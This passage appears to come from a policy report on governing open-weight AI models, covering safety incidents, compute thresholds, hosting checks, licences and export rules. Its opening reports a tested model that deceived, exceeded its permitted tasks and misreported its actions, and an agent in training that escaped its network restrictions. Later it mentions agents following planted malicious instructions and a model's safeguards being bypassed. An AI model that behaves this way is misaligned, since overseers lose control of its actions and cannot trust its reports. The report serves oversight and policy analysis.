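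OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

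Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the trade-off behind the decision. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent agent is also more likely to continue without permission. By not loosening its standard, OpenAI gave up the chance to sell a more persistent coding agent in October. However, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it replaced the shelved model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

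Customers would also have disliked many of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A programmer does not want an agent that changes files without permission and then gives a false account of what it did. Competition may encourage developers to be cautious about such faults, because a more trustworthy agent is a better product. The same is true of agent hijacking, which the closed American models in CAISI's test resisted longer than GLM-5.2. Refusing to write an exploit is different, because the customer who asked for it gains nothing from the refusal. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep an unpopular safeguard when customers could go elsewhere.

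Another incident that September shows why stricter rules may not be enough. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes, although Mint does not give this alert's priority. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

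### Pressure from open and closed rivals

Open-weight developers still take a small share of the revenue frontier developers compete for. In July 2026, Anthropic alone received several times as much revenue through Vercel's gateway as the four open-weight developers combined. OpenAI therefore has more revenue to win from Anthropic than from Moonshot or DeepSeek, at least among customers like Vercel's. If OpenAI releases a model early to keep up with a rival, that rival is more likely to be a closed developer than an open-weight one.

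Rai reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower AI development. The racing model would predict that companies that want to be more careful but fear being overtaken will call for everyone to slow down. Such a call is also easy to make, since neither company has to slow down unless the others agree.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best example of an open-weight model changing how closed developers behave. Mowshowitz writes that after its release in early 2025, other developers had to bring forward various models and features, and to let users see their models' reasoning as DeepSeek did. Mowshowitz attributes part of R1's impact to its free app and favourable timing, so later open-weight models may have less effect. An earlier release does not necessarily mean less safety testing, because the developer may have been holding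 back a finished product.

Open-weight models probably push closed developers to loosen refusals more than to release models sooner. If a customer's legitimate security work triggers a filter on one closed model, it may well trigger a similar filter on another, but the customer can run an open-weight model with no filter. Closed developers have responded partly by vetting customers for wider access, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, which lets them keep those customers without removing the safeguard for everyone.

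Competition from open-weight models can give closed developers a commercial reason to monitor more. The account monitoring that helps them catch rivals distilling their models can also reveal cyberattacks. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capabilities to spread soon beyond a few American companies. In its cybersecurity action plan, it cites this as a reason to give trusted defenders wider access to its tools, rather than to weaken safeguards for all users.

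## Where oversight can still be applied after release

How cautious a developer chooses to be depends partly on what its rivals do, but a law can hold them all to the same minimum standard. However, nobody supervises private copies of an open-weight model, so the law has to apply to the companies that handle the model before it reaches users.

| Point | What a law could require | How a determined user could avoid it |
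|---|---|---|
| Training | Leave out dangerous material, report large training runs | Retrain the model on what is missing |
| Release decision | Test the model, then delay or withhold the weights | Use another developer's weights |
| Download site | Remove dangerous versions, check who downloads | Get a copy elsewhere |
| Host | Check customers, monitor requests | Choose a laxer host or rent bare chips |
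| Product builder | Name the underlying model, test the product | Use the weights directly |
| Buyer | List the models in use, exclude some | Ignore the rule |

Only measures at the first three points can affect someone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It exempts free and open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe such thresholds as a proxy for capability.

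Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code accepts that developers can hardly monitor released weights, and instead stresses safeguards before release and warnings to companies that build on the model.

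California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will put similar duties on large developers from January 2027 and give them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

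A common estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

because processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about four more. The table uses this formula to show how much text a developer would need to train on before each threshold applied.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California) |
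|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 billion | 556 trillion | 5,560 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about a third of what the EU threshold requires. If Moonshot trained K3 on only slightly more text than that, K3 passed the EU threshold. It would have needed about ten times as much to pass California's, unless reinforcement learning added a great deal of computing. The likely results are:

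| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, for K3 | Covered, probably with the systemic-risk duties | Probably not covered |
| DeepSeek, for a model like V3 | Covered, with the open-source exemption | Not covered |
| A US host of either model, unmodified | Not covered as the developer | Not covered, because it did not train the model |

DeepSeek's newer models may also have passed the EU threshold, depending on how long the company trained them. In California, revenue matters only for developers that have already passed the compute test. If a later Kimi model passed that test, Moonshot would have to publish a framework only if it also had $500 million in annual sales. The New York and Illinois laws target the same class of large developers, so they would probably not apply to Moonshot either.

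The state laws therefore tend to miss developers that reach high performance with little compute. In a comparison with V3, Du puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold. Toh and Jain note that compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. They would use it only to set a minimum level of scrutiny and would give more weight to tests of dangerous capabilities.

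A company that alters a model can also take on the developer's duties in the EU. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as whether the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, this generally means retraining with more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes an unrestricted K3 would normally not take on these duties.

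The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the EU market. Neither measure would recall the copies that people already have.

### Chinese rules on release

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Before offering a model to the public in China, a company must submit it to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it meets the state's content controls, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model that avoids forbidden political subjects could therefore pass even if it is good at breaking into networks.

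China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, deals more directly with misuse. It asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, name prohibited uses and tell people who download a model the risks they are taking on. These are recommendations, and they rely on downloaders' cooperation.

A Chinese export ban would restrict the release itself. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions that could cover open weights, and the Ministry of Commerce has since drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the ban took effect and covered weights, Chinese officials would have more direct control over what Americans can download than any American regulator has.

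### Download sites

Tse and colleagues say oversight "actually happens" on sites such as Hugging Face, its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, and GitHub, because outsiders find and inspect models there. A site can require documentation, remove a version adapted for crime, or release a model only to approved users. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved users in 2023, but a copy was circulating publicly within about two weeks.

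A person who retrains a model and uploads the result may leave out the original's restrictions on use, and Tse and colleagues cite research showing that this happens often. Developers are experimenting with fingerprints, patterns in the weights that would show which model a copy came from. Users can remove these fingerprints with some effort, but they could still help a hosting site find careless re-uploads and help investigators after an attack.

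### Whether hosts can serve as a checkpoint

K3 needs a dozen data-centre chips just to load, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own hardware. If most people must rent the model, hosts can check customers and monitor requests much as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about where such checks must move once a developer releases the weights.

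This works for most customers but less well for determined criminals, because they can rent chips and run the model themselves. A company that rents out only chips knows who pays the bill but doesn't usually read the prompts. Two machines with eight chips each could hold K3, and would cost about $770 to $1,540 a day at the rental prices mentioned earlier, $2 to $4 per chip-hour. An organised group could afford that for a week, though it would also need someone able to set up the model.

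Users can run smaller models on their own hardware, without a host. K3's file works out at about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot has already compressed it heavily. At the same rate, the weights of Qwen3-Coder-Next would take up about 45 gigabytes, which fits on one powerful workstation. Those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would take up about 310 gigabytes, too much for most individuals but manageable for a small company.

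Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, hosts can monitor how people use a new capability for about a year before people can run it at home. Defenders could use that time to make repairs, but regulators could not rely on hosts for oversight permanently.

Hosts' published terms address commercial rivalry more than misuse. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers from using Moonshot's Kimi models to build or train competing models and from removing Moonshot's notices. These conditions protect Moonshot's business but would not help anyone notice a customer developing an exploit.

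### What Kimi K3's licence asks

The K3 licence, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, requires users to obey the law. It contains no list of forbidden uses and no duty to filter requests, keep records or report abuse. Its other conditions are commercial:

- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.
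- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
- Neither condition applies to purely internal use, or to K3 obtained through Moonshot or a host it has certified.

The $20 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it. Moonshot could therefore use its agreements to require monitoring from most large hosts. The Chinese company Chinasoft International has signed such an agreement without disclosing the terms, according to Outlook Business, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers safety.

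Willison (2026) counted seven companies selling K3 on OpenRouter on the day of its release, compared with the more than 40 that later sold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Seven hosts would be easier for a regulator to supervise. But a licence does little to stop people who already intend to break the law. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

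### The November rule on rented chips

The US government has already begun requiring data centres to check their customers, though for a different purpose. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

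The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide the information counts as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

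The rule mainly affects training, because it limits how much computing power Moonshot or DeepSeek can rent abroad. It does little to restrict people who use their finished models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, so a Chinese company could run 11 installations of that size and stay below the limit. The rule does not cover a criminal outside the restricted countries. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it does apply to customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. A large overseas data centre that served Kimi on Moonshot's behalf might therefore need a licence.

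The same method could in principle apply to hosts of powerful open-weight models, which would have to verify their customers and keep records. But the legal basis is uncertain even for chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had asked Congress to extend its authority. The November rule also scrapped an unenforced control on exporting model weights, so American export policy has moved towards regulating chips rather than models.

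### Product builders and buyers

K3's licence requires builders of very large products to disclose that they use the model, unless they rent it from a certified host. Otherwise, buyers usually have to ask which model a product uses. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* advises companies to list their base models and altered versions, and to find out where each model runs, what data leaves their systems and what executable code came with the weights.

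Buyers should also test the exact version they plan to use. NIST found that agents running the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as agents running American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, but that result may not hold for newer DeepSeek versions. For any agent, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deciding in advance who approves its access, who watches its behaviour and who can stop it, according to TechInformed.

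The US government has used its position as a buyer to exclude one developer. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, and published the order in October. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use the products. The defence and intelligence authorities issued parallel orders, which Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes as narrower.

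ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists the department's reasons, including DeepSeek's storage of data in China and flaws in its iPhone app. These problems concern DeepSeek's own services, so an agency that ran the weights on its own computers would avoid both. Yet the civilian order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

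That wording clearly seems to cover a chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights, but it might also cover ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including into subcontractors' work, and report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A finished program may not show which model helped write it, so the inquiry will depend largely on what programmers remember and admit.

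The order doesn't mention Kimi, Qwen or GLM. An agency could replace DeepSeek with another Chinese model, which is one reason the House committees want to extend the exclusion to all of them.

### Obstacles to a ban on published weights

A government can choose what it buys much more easily than it can forbid citizens to download something already public. American export rules exempt widely published software, and sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials". Harvard Law Review traces both exceptions to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. That protection may not rule out every restriction on weights, but it would give opponents of a ban a strong argument in court.

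Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official cited by Interconnected, thinks courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information. K3's licence weakens this defence for hosts, because a host that signs a contract with Moonshot and pays it a share of revenue is plainly doing business with a Chinese company. The government could stop such a deal with sanctions or with its powers to block risky technology transactions. DeepSeek requires no such contract, so hosting its models is harder to prohibit.

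A ban would also need a defined scope. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how one would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a version that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Counting the improved version as Chinese would extend the ban to many American products, but exempting it could let companies avoid the ban with a few days of retraining.

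Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews mean little unless the government bans models that fail them. It compares the objection that only law-abiding people would obey a ban to an argument against gun control. Reputable hosts and large companies would comply with a ban, which would remove the easiest way to use a model the size of K3. A ban would have less effect on small models, and it would take tools away from law-abiding defenders such as Hugging Face before it affected foreign attackers.

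Just Security proposes making access to the American market conditional on tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, with the same tests for models from every country. Chinese developers could hardly object in principle, since China already screens models before public use. But the condition would bind them only if they valued American revenue. Moonshot's licence shows that it does. A developer that gives its weights away without a contract would lose less by being shut out of the market.

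### Staged release and audits

Several proposals concentrate on the period before release, when a developer can still change its mind. Tse and colleagues wrote theirs jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights.
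- **Yellow:** the developer limits access, for example to vetted researchers or a hosted service, while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

They argue that an open-weight model should enter a stricter zone at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Testers should have access to the model's weights and internal states, and should try to retrain it to cause harm. A model that exceeds the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation.

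Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Security partners tested it in controlled settings, customers then gained hosted access, and the weights followed. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in most attempts the following month, which shows that releasing a model in stages guarantees little. The framework would be more convincing if it gave numerical limits and let someone other than the developer decide whether a model had passed. Tse and colleagues instead recommend a "holistic judgment", which a company eager to publish could easily make in its own favour.

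Toh and Jain would give that decision to a public regulator or safety institute, which would assign each model to one of three tiers. Models at or near the frontier would never be downloadable. That restriction would preserve the ability to monitor users and withdraw access, but it would end the competition between hosts and the independence from suppliers that supporters of open weights value most. The scheme would also need agreement between countries, because one government's tiers would not stop a release elsewhere. A 2024 American government review, which Toh and Jain cite, found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended building the capacity to monitor open models. Kimi K3 appeared two years later, so that finding needs to be reassessed.

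Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for others. A big cloud company would spend about $57,000 to run K3 on 64 chips for a month, and retraining the model to do harm would take several times as many chips, plus expert staff. Moonshot, which raised more than $2 billion in May, could afford that. Delay may hurt it more, since a two-month audit would have lasted nearly as long as K3.1 Pro took to catch up with frontier closed models. Confidentiality should be less of a problem than with closed models, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway.

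A university or start-up might not be able to afford such an audit, and a rule that covered every release would leave only large companies able to publish models. Tse and colleagues therefore limit their framework to models near the frontier, but this excludes small developers that retrain a powerful model and publish the result. Auditing thousands of altered versions one by one is impractical, so the original audit would have to establish what capabilities retraining can bring out. A small developer would then need a new test only if the model's capabilities changed substantially.

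Government testing could also reduce the burden on small developers. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Just Security reports that a bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. If CAISI received weights a month before release instead of downloading them afterwards, the main burden on a small developer would be the delay.
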